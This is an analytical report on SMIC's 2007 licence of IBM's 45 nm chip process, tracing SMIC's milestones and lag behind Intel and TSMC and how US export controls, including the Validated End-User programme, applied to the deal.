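# SMIC's licence for IBM's 45 nm chip process and what it suggests for export controls

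## What a process licence transfers and what export controls cover

A semiconductor process licence is a contract that lets one chipmaker use another's manufacturing method. In December 2007, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a Shanghai foundry (a company that manufactures chips designed by others), bought a licence to IBM's 45-nanometre (nm) process (SMIC and IBM, 2007). SMIC reported its first working wafers a year later, about 13 months after Intel began selling 45 nm processors.

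SMIC's licence is relevant to US export controls, which restrict what companies may send abroad. IBM's contract covered a manufacturing method, and SMIC still had to install the machines to carry it out. Much of the debate over Chinese chipmaking has been about such machines. Whether the method deserves the same attention depends on what a buyer gets with it and how much time it saves.

### How a fab makes a chip

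A chip factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and builds circuits on it layer by layer. *Export Controls* (2008), a report on sales of chipmaking equipment to China by the US Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counts more than 250 steps, which take about two months on equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The process relies mainly on four operations. Deposition tools lay a thin film on the wafer. Photolithography tools shine light through a patterned mask onto the film. Etching tools remove the material that the pattern leaves unprotected, and implantation tools change how well selected areas conduct electricity. The fab repeats these operations with different materials and patterns until it has finished the transistors and the wiring between them.

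A node is a generation of this technology, named in nanometres (billionths of a metre), such as 90, 65, 45 or 32 nm. By GAO's rule of thumb, each new node doubles the number of transistors on a wafer. The name no longer matches any one measured feature. In Intel's 45 nm process, the transistor gates were 35 nm long, the same as in its 65 nm process, and were spaced 160 nm apart. Two companies' "45 nm" chips can differ in density and speed, so a shared node name is only a rough sign that their technology is equally advanced.

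A fab needs more than the right tools to make working chips. An etching machine will run at many combinations of gas, pressure, power and time, and the fab has to find the one that suits each layer, given the steps that come before and after. If a chip had a 99% chance of surviving each of 250 steps, independently of the others, about 8% of chips would work at the end (0.99^250). At 99.9% per step, about 78% would. Real defects do not follow this simple model, but losses do compound across steps, which is why chipmakers spend years tuning a process after the machines arrive.

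The Chinese memory maker Fujian Jinhua offers a rough test of how much a fab depends on people as well as machines. According to Khan (2020), in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, the company had just built a $6 billion plant and was bringing its tools online when the US government cut it off from American suppliers in 2018. Staff from the toolmaker Applied Materials left the same day, and engineers from three other suppliers soon followed. Fujian Jinhua halted operations in 2019. The case doesn't show how much the engineers' departure contributed, because the same measure also stopped deliveries of American tools and materials.

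### What the buyer of a process gets

All that tuning gives a chipmaker a process platform, which is the complete recipe for making chips at a node. It includes the sequence of steps, the settings of each tool, and test structures, which are small patterns on the wafer that engineers measure to check that the process is working properly. It also includes design rules, which give the smallest widths and spacings that the fab can reliably print, and transistor models, which let a designer simulate a circuit before it is made.

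Foundries give chip designers only part of the information about a process, in a process design kit. The *Europractice Design Kit Licence Agreement* (2023) from Pragmatic, a British maker of flexible chips, defines the kit as technology files, device models, design rules, manuals and other documentation. The step sequence and tool settings, which a company buying a whole process needs most, stay inside the fab.

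Contracts identify a process platform largely by the documents that describe it. In one agreement, Motorola undertook to transfer a series of logic processes. The agreement describes each one briefly, for example as a copper-wired process with 0.22-micron design rules and a 0.15-micron gate, and refers to a list of documents for the full definition. A separate appendix is used only to check whether Motorola has met its obligation to transfer the process.

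A process licence can include a patent licence, documents and models, and hands-on engineering help. Lucent's *License and Technology Transfer Agreement* with the Singapore foundry Chartered Semiconductor covers these in separate articles headed "Grants of Rights", "Information Furnished" and "Services to Be Provided".

A patent licence protects the buyer from a lawsuit over those patents. It adds nothing to what the buyer knows, because patent offices publish patents for anyone to read. A firm that already had a working process might want a licence for the legal protection alone.

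The documents and models are different because their owner has never published them. They contain recipes, specifications and measured data that record know-how, the knowledge of how to make a process work. Lucent's agreement lists "restricted" technical information separately from the ordinary kind, and it also lists information belonging to Chartered. Chinese firms were buying such material well before SMIC's deal with IBM. Jazz Semiconductor's *Technology License and Transfer Agreement* (2003) with Shanghai Hua Hong NEC, another Chinese foundry, covers process technology and design kits for several kinds of wafer.

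The engineering help conveys know-how that was never written down, or that makes sense only when someone who has run the process explains it. SMIC (2008) reported that it had built a team to work with IBM on the transfer, and its project leader thanked IBM for technical support. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, gives a similar reason for reviewing foreign employees. Its *Deemed Export FAQs* describe side-by-side work in a laboratory or on a production floor as the most effective way to disclose sensitive technical information.

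Only the documents and the help can shorten a development schedule. How much they shorten it must depend on what the buyer can already do, since a team that has brought up the previous node will get more out of a recipe than one that has not. A licensee is also in a weaker position than a development partner, whose engineers learn why the recipe looks as it does. The licensee receives only the finished recipe and has to redo more of the work at the next node. IBM developed its processes with such partners, and Infineon (2007), the German chipmaker, announced that these joint agreements would extend to a 32 nm process and its design kits.

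### The milestones between contract and volume production

After signing, the buyer installs any tools it lacks, matches them to the seller's recipe and starts running test wafers. SMIC describes its first 11 months in the same order, starting with equipment, then a transfer team, then "technology qualification vehicles", which are test chips for checking that a process meets its specification.

The next public milestone is usually the yield lot, an early batch of wafers run through the whole process to measure what share of the chips work. SMIC announced its first 45 nm yield lot on 8 December 2008. It ran the wafers under test conditions set by IBM and reported "strong yields" without giving a number. A good yield lot shows that the process can work, but not that it works consistently, that the chips last for years, or that they cost little enough to attract buyers.

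Qualification addresses the first two of those doubts through repeated lots and reliability tests. Some customers accept risk production, which is limited output from a process the foundry has not yet fully qualified. Volume production is regular commercial output, and outsiders can track it through its share of the foundry's revenue. When SMIC announced its yield lot, it was planning to meet customers' production schedules in 2009, so by its own account it had not yet started volume production.

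The lag between a leader and a follower is the time between their reaching the same milestone at the same node. An invented example shows what happens when the milestones differ. Count the months from the leader's first yield lot:

| Milestone | Leader | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First yield lot | month 0 | month 30 | 30 months |
| Risk production | month 12 | month 45 | 33 months |
| First product on sale | month 18 | month 54 | 36 months |
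| 10% of revenue | month 24 | month 72 | 48 months |

The follower is two and a half to four years behind when both companies are measured at the same milestone. The lag shrinks to one year if the follower's yield lot (month 30) is compared with the leader's first product (month 18). The 13-month gap between Intel's launch and SMIC's announcement is likewise measured between different milestones. It also depends on which company is treated as the leader. The Japanese firm Matsushita began mass-producing 45 nm chips in June 2007, five months before Intel's first product and 18 months before SMIC's yield lot.

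A lag also describes only a company's best process, which may account for very little of what it makes. In 2008, GAO put China about one generation, or one to two years, behind the United States because China's most advanced firm was producing at 65 nm while American firms were at 45 nm. But GAO also quoted an industry estimate for 2006 that 82% of China's production capacity was four to seven generations old, and that only about 7% of its chips were within one generation of the leading edge.

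### What the export rules cover

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US rules for items with both civil and military uses, cover goods, software and technology. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (August 2026 text), they apply to items in the United States, items of US origin anywhere in the world, and some foreign-made items that contain US content or derive from US technology or software. For most destinations, including China, foreign technology mixed with controlled US technology comes under the rules once the US part exceeds 25% of its value. A Japanese or European firm licensing a process to a Chinese buyer may therefore fall outside the rules, depending on how much US technology the process contains.

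BIS defines "technology" as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, among other activities. The information may take almost any form, including manuals, drawings, models, formulae and conversation. Production includes every stage from product engineering to quality assurance. A process platform easily fits this definition.

These rules cover some parts of a process licence but not others. Patents fall outside them. *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (BIS, 2016) explains that anyone can get the information from the public record and pass it on, so a control could not restrict access. Published information falls outside for much the same reason. Under eCFR's *Published*, the government's online text of the provision, information qualifies if the public can obtain it without restrictions on spreading it further. A confidential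 recipe does not qualify, so the documents and models remain subject to the rules.

With some exceptions, BIS does not control services such as engineering help in themselves, but it does control any technology that someone releases while performing them. When asked whether a US professor needs a licence to advise a foreign company on making submicron devices, BIS answered "Possibly", because it depends on what the professor tells the company. Even if an engineer explains a controlled step to a visiting Chinese colleague in New York, BIS treats the conversation as an export to China.

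Coming under the EAR does not mean that a transaction needs the government's permission. That depends on further rules, and Khan sorts them into two kinds. List-based controls name particular items. End-use and end-user controls restrict what an item may be used for or who may receive it. The best known of the second kind is the Entity List, which names organisations to which exports of items under the EAR need permission. (The Validated End-User programme, which SMIC joined in October 2007, works the other way and lets approved companies receive listed items without individual permission.)

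Under the list-based controls, technology is controlled if it is "required" to develop, produce or use a listed item, according to BIS's *General Technology and Software Notes*. BIS gives the example of a product that is listed only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. If techniques A, B and C together get a manufacturer to 399 MHz, and adding D and E takes it past 400, only D and E count as required. By that logic, much of a chip process could escape control even where the chip is listed, because many of the process's steps are also used to make older, unlisted chips. The list can also be stricter on technical knowledge than on products. In 2020, by Khan's tally, the United States did not control exports of ordinary computer processors to China but did control related technical data. BIS has since written rules specifically for "advanced-node" chips, and how far they cover process licensing depends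 on their wording.

The word "licence" has two meanings here. A process licence is a contract between companies, and the licensee is the buyer, in this case SMIC. An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient, and under the US system, as GAO notes, the licensee is the exporter. A company can hold either one without the other. IBM could sign a valid contract with SMIC and still need an export licence before sending some of the documents. A toolmaker may need an export licence for a machine that involves no process licence.

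Whether process licences need their own export control depends on how much they shorten the buyer's lag and how far that effect depends on access to tools. Measuring the time saved requires an estimate of how long the buyer would have taken to develop the process alone, up to a milestone that matters, such as volume production. A buyer that cannot get the tools for a node has little use for the recipe, so controlling process licences would add little to controlling tools. But if the buyer already has the tools or can still buy them, the seller's know-how may be the main thing it lacks.

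## SMIC's licence for IBM's 45 nm process, 2007 to 2012

When SMIC signed its contract with IBM on 26 December 2007, it was the largest foundry in mainland China, though far smaller than the market leader, Taiwan's TSMC. Its 2006 sales were $1.47 billion, according to Taipei Times (2007), just ahead of the $1.44 billion of its nearest rival, Singapore's Chartered. SMIC made chips on wafers 200 mm and 300 mm across, but IBM's licence covered only the 300 mm wafers, which have 2.25 times the area and so yield more than twice as many chips each.

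When SMIC licensed IBM's 45 nm process, its own most advanced process was 65 nm. SMIC was still bringing that process up, and customers were still qualifying their products on it.

### The process IBM was selling

IBM's research group, whose partners included Chartered, Samsung and Infineon, worked on a common platform: processes similar enough for a customer to have one design made in several companies' fabs. SMIC was not a member, but it licensed the group's 45 nm process late in its development. A source close to the deal told Reuters that the licence complied with US export rules and could lead to cooperation among IBM's partners in China (*China's SMIC Licenses Chip Technology*, 2007).

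The licence covered "bulk CMOS", the kind of process that foundry customers mostly wanted. CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) is the standard way of building logic circuits. It uses pairs of transistors that switch on alternately, which keeps power use low. "Bulk" means that the transistors sit directly in an ordinary silicon wafer. IBM made its own server processors on a more expensive wafer with an insulating layer buried under the surface, and the contract did not include that technology.

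The process came in two versions. The low-power version is for battery-powered devices such as phones, where transistors should leak as little current as possible when off. The high-performance version switches faster, which suits graphics and networking chips. It includes a step in which the fab grows small regions of silicon-germanium beside some of the transistors. The atoms in this material sit slightly further apart than in pure silicon, so it squeezes the neighbouring silicon, which lets charge move through that silicon more quickly.

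In December 2007 IBM had not yet shipped 45 nm products in bulk, as InternetNews noted in *China's Largest Chipmaker Gets IBM 45nm Tech* (2007). SMIC was therefore paying for a process that IBM had not yet proved in volume production.

### Why IBM sold and SMIC bought

When the companies announced the deal, Kevin Hutchings, IBM's head of intellectual property licensing, cited the rapid growth of the Chinese market and SMIC's position as the country's largest foundry. InternetNews reported that IBM was also trying to win support for its approach to 45 nm and find partners for a 32 nm process it planned to offer from 2009. IBM could spread the cost of developing a process over far fewer chips than Intel could, so fees from other chipmakers probably mattered more to it.

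The sale put IBM in competition with one of its partners, Chartered. IBM was Chartered's second-largest customer. The analyst Donald Lu expected Chartered to lose some market share if SMIC raised its output of advanced chips in 2009. Chartered's chief executive, Chia Song Hwee, answered that his company had an early start with 45 nm customers.

SMIC licensed IBM's 45 nm process mainly to avoid the expense of developing its own. Until the 65 nm node it had developed its processes in-house, according to Design & Reuse's *SMIC tips 40-nm, enters 32-nm talks with IBM* (2008), though TSMC was then suing it over trade secrets. SMIC's research and development budget was $97 million in 2007, about 6% of sales, and some of it was still going to 65 nm.

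SMIC also needed more logic work for its 300 mm fabs. It had been filling spare capacity with memory chips, and in early 2008 it agreed with its customers to leave that business. Its memory wafer sales fell from $428 million in 2007, more than a quarter of total sales, to $72 million in 2008. SMIC's head of marketing later said the 45 nm project confirmed the decision to concentrate on logic.

### Terms and price

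SMIC was listed in Hong Kong, and the exchange required it to publish a notice of the deal. The notice, SMIC (2007), does not give the total price of the technology. According to the notice, SMIC negotiated the deal at arm's length and would pay from its own funds. SMIC also wrote that it could not attribute any separate income to the licence, because IBM's technology would be only part of what went into its 300 mm business.

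SMIC did not list the licence contract among the exhibits in its *Form 20-F* for 2009, the annual report that foreign companies file with US regulators, though it did list its settlement with TSMC and the sale of a stake to Datang, a Chinese telecoms group. Several of the licence's terms are therefore not public, including any royalty per wafer, how much engineering help IBM owed and whether SMIC could use the process outside its own fabs.

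SMIC's accounts give a rough upper limit on the fee. In 2007 SMIC bought technology, patents and licences worth $187.6 million from all suppliers, up from about $15 million the year before. These purchases came to $1.0 million in 2008 and $23.3 million in 2009. SMIC signed with IBM five days before the end of 2007, so it might have booked the fee that year or later. The three years' purchases total $212 million, and the IBM licence must have cost less than that unless SMIC recorded part of the fee after 2009 or paid royalties that it charged to running costs.

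SMIC paid for these licences in instalments. At the end of 2007 it owed $142.6 million on its licence agreements, of which $74.1 million was due in 2008 and the rest over the following three years, according to its accounts for that year. By the end of 2009 the debt had fallen to $29.0 million. The accounts do not show IBM's share of any of these sums.

Even the upper limit on the licence's cost is small compared with the $717 million that SMIC spent on plant and equipment in 2007. Investors still valued the licence highly. SMIC's shares rose 15% on the news, to HK$0.85 by midday. With about 18.6 billion shares in issue, the rise added about $260 million to the company's value. That was more than SMIC spent on all its licences that year, though a half-day price move is a crude measure of the licence's value.

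### From contract to working wafers

SMIC first meant to run IBM's process in a new fab. In February 2008 Semiconductor Digest (2008) reported that the company would set up a unit in Shenzhen with 200 mm and 300 mm lines, and that the 300 mm line would use the 45 nm process. Richard Chang, SMIC's founder and chief executive, said that the city would provide financing and build the facilities. In October 2008, SMIC's published plans had 45 nm and 40 nm technology ready for delivery in 2009. (A 40 nm process is a slightly shrunken version of a 45 nm one, and companies often report the two together.)

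The low-power version came first. SMIC announced its yield lot on 8 December 2008, 348 days after signing the licence. According to SMIC, the work had finished ahead of schedule, and it already had agreements with lead customers for production in 2009. It also had a transistor model ready for designers.

IBM finished transferring the high-performance version in March 2009, and SMIC's first yield lot for it followed in June. SMIC reported that this lot had produced a test chip with a good yield, even with the added silicon-germanium step. About 18 months after signing the licence, SMIC had made working wafers with both versions of the process.

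This was fast by SMIC's standards. Its in-house 65 nm process had reached customer qualification by December 2007 but did not enter risk production until the third quarter of 2009. The licence let SMIC produce working 45 nm wafers, at least in a test lot, more than half a year before it started risk production at 65 nm.

### From working wafers to revenue

In September 2009 Chang told shareholders in SMIC's *Announcement of Unaudited Interim Results* (2009) that the company aimed to complete full qualification of its 45 nm process by the end of the year. The announcement also reports that qualification was on track and that customers were developing low-power 45 nm products.

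SMIC missed the date by at least a year. In its annual report for 2009, filed in June 2010, it said that its Shanghai 300 mm fab, which was to run the 45 nm process, was still in a research and development phase and that it was installing tools there. The most advanced process it listed for that fab was 90 nm. It said it would keep spending significant amounts on 65 nm and 45 nm development during 2010. It included 45 nm in its range of process technology but offered customers fabrication services only down to 65 nm.

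The 45 nm and 40 nm low-leakage processes passed qualification in 2011, and SMIC began risk production in the fourth quarter, according to its *Announcement of 2011 Annual Results*. The announcement does not list the high-performance version among its achievements. SMIC had developed the 40 nm version itself by extending the process it licensed, so some of the first output may have come from a process that IBM never supplied in that form.

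SMIC (2012) called this stage "early risk production" and put it at 0.3% of the quarter's $289.6 million in revenue, or less than $0.9 million. At SMIC's average wafer price for the year, that equals about 500 wafers of 300 mm. The real number was probably lower, since wafers made on the newest processes cost more than the average. The new chief executive, Tzu-Yin Chiu, nonetheless described the 45/40 nm service as competitive with those of SMIC's peers.

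Most of SMIC's advanced revenue in 2012 still came from the previous node, 65 nm. In the second quarter, the 65 nm process and its 55 nm derivative brought in nearly a third of revenue. SMIC's *Announcement of Unaudited Interim Results* (2012), published in August, gives no share for 45/40 nm, only a target of continued growth in the second half. The 65 nm process is a guide to what that growth might look like. It made up 5.4% of wafer revenue in 2010, the first full year after it entered risk production, and 18.5% in 2011. If 45/40 nm followed the same path, it would have reached about 5% of revenue in 2012 and become a substantial business in 2013, more than five years after the contract.

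### How far behind SMIC was

Intel showed working 45 nm memory test chips in January 2006 and began selling 45 nm processors in November 2007. TSMC announced volume production of its 40 nm process, in general-purpose and low-power versions, on 17 November 2008. The first customer wafers had entered production that October, after both versions passed qualification (TSMC, 2008).

| SMIC's milestone | Leader's milestone | Gap | Like for like? |
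|---|---|---|---|
| First yield lot, December 2008 | Intel's first product on sale, November 2007 | 13 months | No |
| First yield lot, December 2008 | Intel's first working test chips, January 2006 | 35 months | Roughly |
| First 45/40 nm revenue, fourth quarter of 2011 | Intel's first product on sale, November 2007 | About 4 years | Yes |
| Risk production, fourth quarter of 2011 | TSMC's first customer wafers, October 2008 | About 3 years | Roughly |
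| Volume production, 2012 at the earliest | TSMC's volume production, November 2008 | More than 3 years | Yes |

All the comparisons except the first show a lag of about three years or more. The fourth row slightly understates SMIC's lag, because TSMC's process had passed full qualification when customer wafers started, while SMIC described its own production as early and risky.

Intel's process was also more advanced. In a transistor, a thin insulating layer separates the gate, which turns the current on and off, from the silicon that carries it. By the 65 nm node this layer was only a few atoms thick, and current leaked through it. At 45 nm Intel switched to a hafnium-based insulator, which could be thicker without weakening the gate's control, and replaced the silicon gate with a metal one. Engineers call the combination a high-k metal gate.

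The process SMIC licensed had neither change. SMIC's high-performance version got its speed from the silicon-germanium step, and IBM and its partners introduced high-k metal gates only at 32 nm. SMIC's first 45 nm wafers therefore had a less advanced transistor than Intel's, despite the shared node name. A PC processor designed for Intel's process would have run slower or hotter on SMIC's.

TSMC is the better comparison because it was a foundry with the same kinds of customers, its 40 nm process kept the older type of gate, and it offered the same two versions. SMIC was about three years behind TSMC when it began risk production. The comparison still favours SMIC slightly, since TSMC's volume production was all at 40 nm, while SMIC's figure combines 40 nm with the less dense 45 nm.

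### Why revenue took three more years

SMIC made its first working wafers in under a year but took almost three more years to sell any. The company did badly in those three years. The financial figures below come from SMIC's 2011 results, which restate earlier years. The share of capacity in use comes from the 2009 annual report and, for the last two years, from the 2011 results.

| Year | Net profit or loss | Spending on plant and equipment | Research and development | Capacity in use | 45 nm process |
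|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | –$19m | $717m | $97m | 91% | Contract signed |
| 2008 | –$440m | $669m | $106m | 86% | First yield lot |
| 2009 | –$964m | $217m | $176m | 75% | Second version works; qualification slips |
| 2010 | +$13m | $492m | $191m | 96% | Still not qualified |
| 2011 | –$247m | $951m | $191m | 69% | Qualification and risk production |

The global slump, the most obvious explanation for the delay, can account for some of it in 2009 but hardly any in 2010. SMIC's sales in the first half of 2009 were 41% lower than a year earlier, and customers put off new designs in a downturn. But TSMC took its 40 nm process into volume production in the middle of the same slump. By 2010 SMIC's fabs were almost full, and its sales of $1.55 billion were slightly above those of 2007, according to SMIC's *Form 20-F* for that year. The 45 nm process still brought in no revenue.

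The slump did more damage through SMIC's finances. The company cut spending on plant and equipment by two thirds in 2009, to only $44.9 million in the first half of the year. The headline loss overstates how short of cash SMIC was, since it includes large write-downs of old equipment and unpaid bills, and operations still brought in $284 million of cash. But money was still tight. In June 2009 SMIC renegotiated a loan for its Beijing fabs to push repayments back to the end of 2011. That November it also settled with TSMC, at a cost of $270 million in its accounts. The settlement included $80 million of notes due in 2010, equal to almost a quarter of SMIC's planned capital spending for that year.

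The cuts fell on the fabs that would have used the IBM process. In December 2008 SMIC still described a 300 mm fab in Shenzhen as under construction. By the middle of 2009 it mentioned only a 200 mm fab there, whose wafers were too small for a process licensed for 300 mm wafers. That left the 300 mm fab in Shanghai, which still needed tools. The state-owned Export-Import Bank of China agreed in June 2009 to lend about $109 million for the Shanghai fab's expansion and general needs. But SMIC planned to spend most of its 2010 budget on its Beijing fabs and the 200 mm fab in Shenzhen.

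Spending on the process picked up in 2011, when SMIC put most of its $765 million capital budget into 65 nm tools in Beijing and 45 nm tools in Shanghai. SMIC qualified the process and began risk production the same year. For 2012 it planned to spend about $430 million, over 80% of it on 300 mm equipment, mainly to raise 45/40 nm capacity in Shanghai. The timing suggests that tools were the main constraint, but this is only one company's history, and SMIC might instead have ordered the tools in 2011 because the process was nearly ready.

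Three people ran SMIC between the first yield lot and the first revenue. Chang was still chief executive in September 2009, David N.K. Wang signed the annual report the following June, and Chiu was in charge by February 2012. The company reported about 700 research and development engineers at the end of 2009 and just over 450 two years later, though it may have counted them differently. It also reorganised the department in 2011. If the drop was real, SMIC lost some of the people most likely to have learned from IBM's engineers. The process still passed qualification during the reorganisation.

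Some of the delay had more to do with what a process licence doesn't provide. Two days after the signing, the Macquarie analyst Warren Lau said that "having the technology is only one part of the game", and that SMIC had plenty to improve in its 65 nm production. SMIC was also slow to commercialise the 65 nm process it had developed in-house, which took at least a year and a half to get from customer trials to risk production.

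One missing piece was the design library, a set of ready-made circuit blocks that customers assemble into chips. At the end of 2009 SMIC offered libraries down to 65 nm and was still developing others. A fabless company, which designs chips but owns no factory, would have had to wait for the new blocks or design its own. SMIC told investors that it usually took three months to a year to get from first contact with a customer about a product to the first shipment. By the end of 2011 it could offer 40 nm customers a design kit and circuit blocks that it had tested in silicon. IBM's recipe may have helped SMIC prepare them, but SMIC and its suppliers still had to do much of the work.

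SMIC's research budget is also evidence that the licence did not replace the company's own engineering. Research spending nearly doubled between 2007 and 2010, and rose most sharply in 2009, when SMIC was cutting almost everything else. The figures include 65 nm and the cost of starting up new fabs, so not all of this went on 45 nm. But SMIC evidently saved on the early research and then had to pay for the long engineering work that followed.

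How much time the licence saved depends on whether something later was holding up the project. Suppose SMIC had developed its own 45 nm process and produced its first working wafers at the end of 2010, two years later than it did with IBM's help. The Shanghai fab would still have lacked most of its tools then. SMIC might therefore have begun risk production not long after the end of 2011, in which case most of the two-year head start would not have brought production forward. If its own process had taken until 2012 to work, the licence would have saved more. SMIC never published a schedule for an in-house 45 nm process, so the licence could have brought revenue forward by anything from a few months to a couple of years.

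SMIC seems to have thought the licence worthwhile. In the first quarter of 2012, with 45/40 nm barely on sale, it signed an agreement with IBM to develop a 28 nm process together, and told shareholders that this would reduce its risk and shorten development.

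## How the US government treated SMIC's 45 and 32 nm plans

No public document shows whether IBM needed an export licence to send SMIC its 45 nm process. But in October 2007, two months before the companies' contract, the US government cleared SMIC to receive American chipmaking tools without individual export licences. In October 2008, SMIC announced that US rules would let it begin work on a 32 nm process.

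### Civilian sales and the two-generation rule

US policy in these years favoured sales to civilian companies in China, and officials approved applications to export listed items there by default. According to GAO in 2002, the main exception was for items that would make a "direct and significant contribution" to Chinese capabilities in fields such as electronic warfare and air superiority. Officials took longer to review applications for those items, or refused them. They could still approve an item that would help the Chinese military or that had a military buyer.

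Officials also had an unwritten aim for chip equipment. In March 2001 the Commerce Department's under secretary for export administration told GAO that the government tried to keep China's chipmakers at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the state of the art. The Commerce, Defense and State departments all denied that this was US policy. Yet Commerce wrote in the same round of comments that it limited "certain exports" of chip equipment to that level and had made exceptions for American companies' own plants in China.

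US officials reviewed nearly $1.6 billion worth of applications to export chip equipment and materials to China between fiscal years 1997 and 2000, and refused about 0.5% of them by value. They approved 65% of the equipment applications and returned most of the rest without a decision. Approved licences usually carried conditions, such as limits on how small a feature the buyer could make with the tool and which customers the buyer could serve.

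By the time of the IBM contract, experts described a stricter version of the rule. *Challenges to Foreign Investment in High-Tech Semiconductor Production in China* (Yinug, 2009) cites their view that the government generally allowed transfers of technology at least three generations old. IBM's process fit neither version, because Intel had begun selling 45 nm chips the month before SMIC signed, making 45 nm the current generation by node name. Either officials had dropped the rule, they made an exception, or IBM did not need their approval.

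Weapons mostly used older chips, which also weakened the military case against a 45 nm process. The F-22 fighter's avionics relied on an Intel processor with 800 nm features, at least four generations behind what Chinese fabs could already make in 2002. A Defense Department official argued that year that advanced chipmaking would still help China with future systems such as phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically. Foundries in China and Taiwan told GAO that they would make as few as three wafers for a single customer, so a military buyer would not have needed its own fab.

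### How far behind China was

GAO measured the gap by comparing the smallest features that fabs in each country could make. For its 2002 report, it spoke to more than 170 people, visited plants in China, and used data from Chinese fabs, Intel, the industry's technology roadmap and a specialist at the University of Maryland. It concluded that China had cut the gap from seven to ten years in 1986 to two years or less. In 2008, GAO reported a one-generation gap, based on the same comparison with newer data, some of it from SMIC.

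The feature sizes below come from the 2002 report and from the chart in GAO's 2008 report. The last column converts them into generations, using GAO's rule of thumb that each generation shrinks features by about 28%.

| Year | China (nm) | United States (nm) | Generations apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4.9 |
| 1994–95 | 3,000 | 350 | 6.5 |
| 1997 | 800 | 250 | 3.5 |
| 1999 | 350 | 180 | 2.0 |
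| 2001–02 | 180 | 130 | 1.0 |
| 2003 | 130 | 90 | 1.1 |
| 2005 | 90 | 65 | 1.0 |
| 2007 | 65 | 45 | 1.1 |

On these figures, the gap grew until the mid-1990s, narrowed quickly over the next seven years and then stayed at about one generation. If the government was trying to keep China two generations behind, it had failed by 2001.

The figures describe only what the best Chinese fab could make, and they depend on what companies told GAO's auditors. In 2002 the Defense Department objected that China was less advanced than GAO reported, citing an SMIC press release. GAO replied that it had met SMIC's senior managers in Shanghai and confirmed its information with them afterwards.

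The 2008 figure of a one-generation lag compares an early Chinese milestone with a late American one, as the 13-month figure for 45 nm does. When GAO credited SMIC with 65 nm, the company was still a year from risk production at that node, while Intel was already selling 45 nm chips.

### Why a refusal did not stop a sale

The United States controlled chip tools together with other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. It had 33 members in 2002 and 40 by 2008. Its Cold War predecessor had required unanimous consent before any member sold listed goods to China or the Soviet bloc. Wassenaar members decide for themselves which sales to approve, and they have no "no-undercut" rule against approving a sale that another member has refused.

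This mattered because the members disagreed about China. GAO found in 2002 that the United States was the only member concerned about China's purchases of chipmaking equipment. In 1998 the US government refused to let Emcore, a New Jersey company, sell a research institute in Hebei a machine for growing the compound semiconductors used in missiles and satellites. The German company Aixtron sold the institute an equivalent machine, and the US government protested to Germany.

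In another such case, SMIC ordered a machine for writing mask patterns from ETEC, a Californian company, in 2001. The export licence took so long that SMIC cancelled the order and bought a machine from Micronic of Sweden. Commerce later approved the sale of a more advanced ETEC machine to SMIC. Equipment makers named six lost sales of this kind, but GAO could verify only these two, so the cases are better evidence of how undercutting worked than of how common it was.

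The State Department replied that without controls China would have obtained better equipment sooner and with fewer limits on its use. That is probably right, but neither side estimated how much time the controls had gained. By 2008 an American refusal could also do little to restrict lithography, the step that matters most for shrinking features. A Dutch company had bought the last competitive American maker of lithography tools in 2001, and the leading suppliers were Dutch and Japanese.

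If the US government had blocked the IBM deal, SMIC could have tried European or Japanese companies. In 2006 it had obtained a process for making memory chips through a deal with Infineon, according to GAO, but it is unclear whether any European or Japanese company would have sold it a 45 nm logic process.

### How SMIC became a validated end-user

In June 2007 BIS changed its rules for China in two directions. It began requiring export licences for 31 kinds of item, previously free of them, when they were for military use in China. It had proposed 47 and shortened the list partly because Chinese buyers could get some of the items elsewhere. It also created the Validated End-User (VEU) programme, to spare approved civilian companies the need for individual licences. As GAO describes it, the programme worked in five steps:

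1. A company, or someone acting for it, sent Commerce a list of the items it wanted and the sites that would receive them. It also agreed to visits by US officials.
2. Commerce examined the company's ownership and its record under the export rules, asked whether the items suited its business, and consulted the intelligence agencies.
3. A committee of officials from several departments, including State, Defense and Energy, voted on the application. Approval had to be unanimous, but a majority could later withdraw it.
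4. BIS published the company's name, sites and permitted items. It also sent the company an unpublished letter with further conditions, which could limit the types of chips the company made with the items and their technical specifications.
5. Exporters could then ship those items to those sites without a licence, for civilian use only. The company kept records, and Commerce reviewed it every six months and could ask to visit.

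BIS approved the first five companies four months later, effective 19 October 2007. They included SMIC, its Shanghai rival Hua Hong NEC and the Chinese subsidiary of Applied Materials. According to BIS's *New BIS Program Changes Export Rules on Targeted Products For Select Companies* (2007), the five accounted for 150 export licences between 2002 and 2006, and about 18% of the value of licensed exports to China in 2006. The committee did not visit the companies before approving them because its members already knew them from their licence applications.

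SMIC's 2007 approval covered its plants in Shanghai, Beijing, Tianjin and Chengdu, and another Chengdu fab that it managed but did not own. It did not cover a 300 mm fab that SMIC was to run in Wuhan, which SMIC planned to add once it was "mature enough to qualify" (Semiconductor Digest, 2007). It also left out Shenzhen, where SMIC soon afterwards planned to run IBM's process.

BIS's *Approved End-Users and Respective Eligible Items for the People's Republic of China* (2007) lists the items, which include equipment for deposition, implantation, etching, wafer handling and lithography, along with light-sensitive coatings, purified gases and other chemicals. SMIC could therefore receive many of the American tools and materials that a 45 nm line needed.

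The list included almost no technology. US control codes start with a number for the field, such as 3 for electronics, and a letter for the type of item, with B for production equipment, C for materials and E for technology. SMIC's entry has codes beginning 3B and 3C but none beginning 3E, which covers chip process technology. Its only technology code is 5E002, in the information security category, and BIS limited that code to information for producing encryption chips that had passed a US review. A foundry might need that information to make a particular customer's chip, but it is not a general manufacturing process.

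BIS could have included process technology in the programme. A February 2025 version of BIS's list of validated end-users includes 3E technology, with limits, for AMD's Chinese subsidiaries and an Intel fab in Dalian. Both companies are American and would have been sending their own technology to their own staff. It is not public whether SMIC asked for 3E technology and failed to get it, or never asked.

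### Whether IBM needed an export licence

SMIC's VEU status did not cover IBM's recipe. If the recipe contained technology that was on the control list for China, IBM needed an individual export licence or one of the standing exceptions to send the documents. Otherwise, IBM could send them without asking the government for permission.

The only contemporary statement on the subject is in *China's SMIC licenses chip technology from IBM* (Torchia, 2007), where the unnamed source told Reuters that the deal complied with US export rules. That would be true if IBM had an export licence, used a licence exception, or needed neither.

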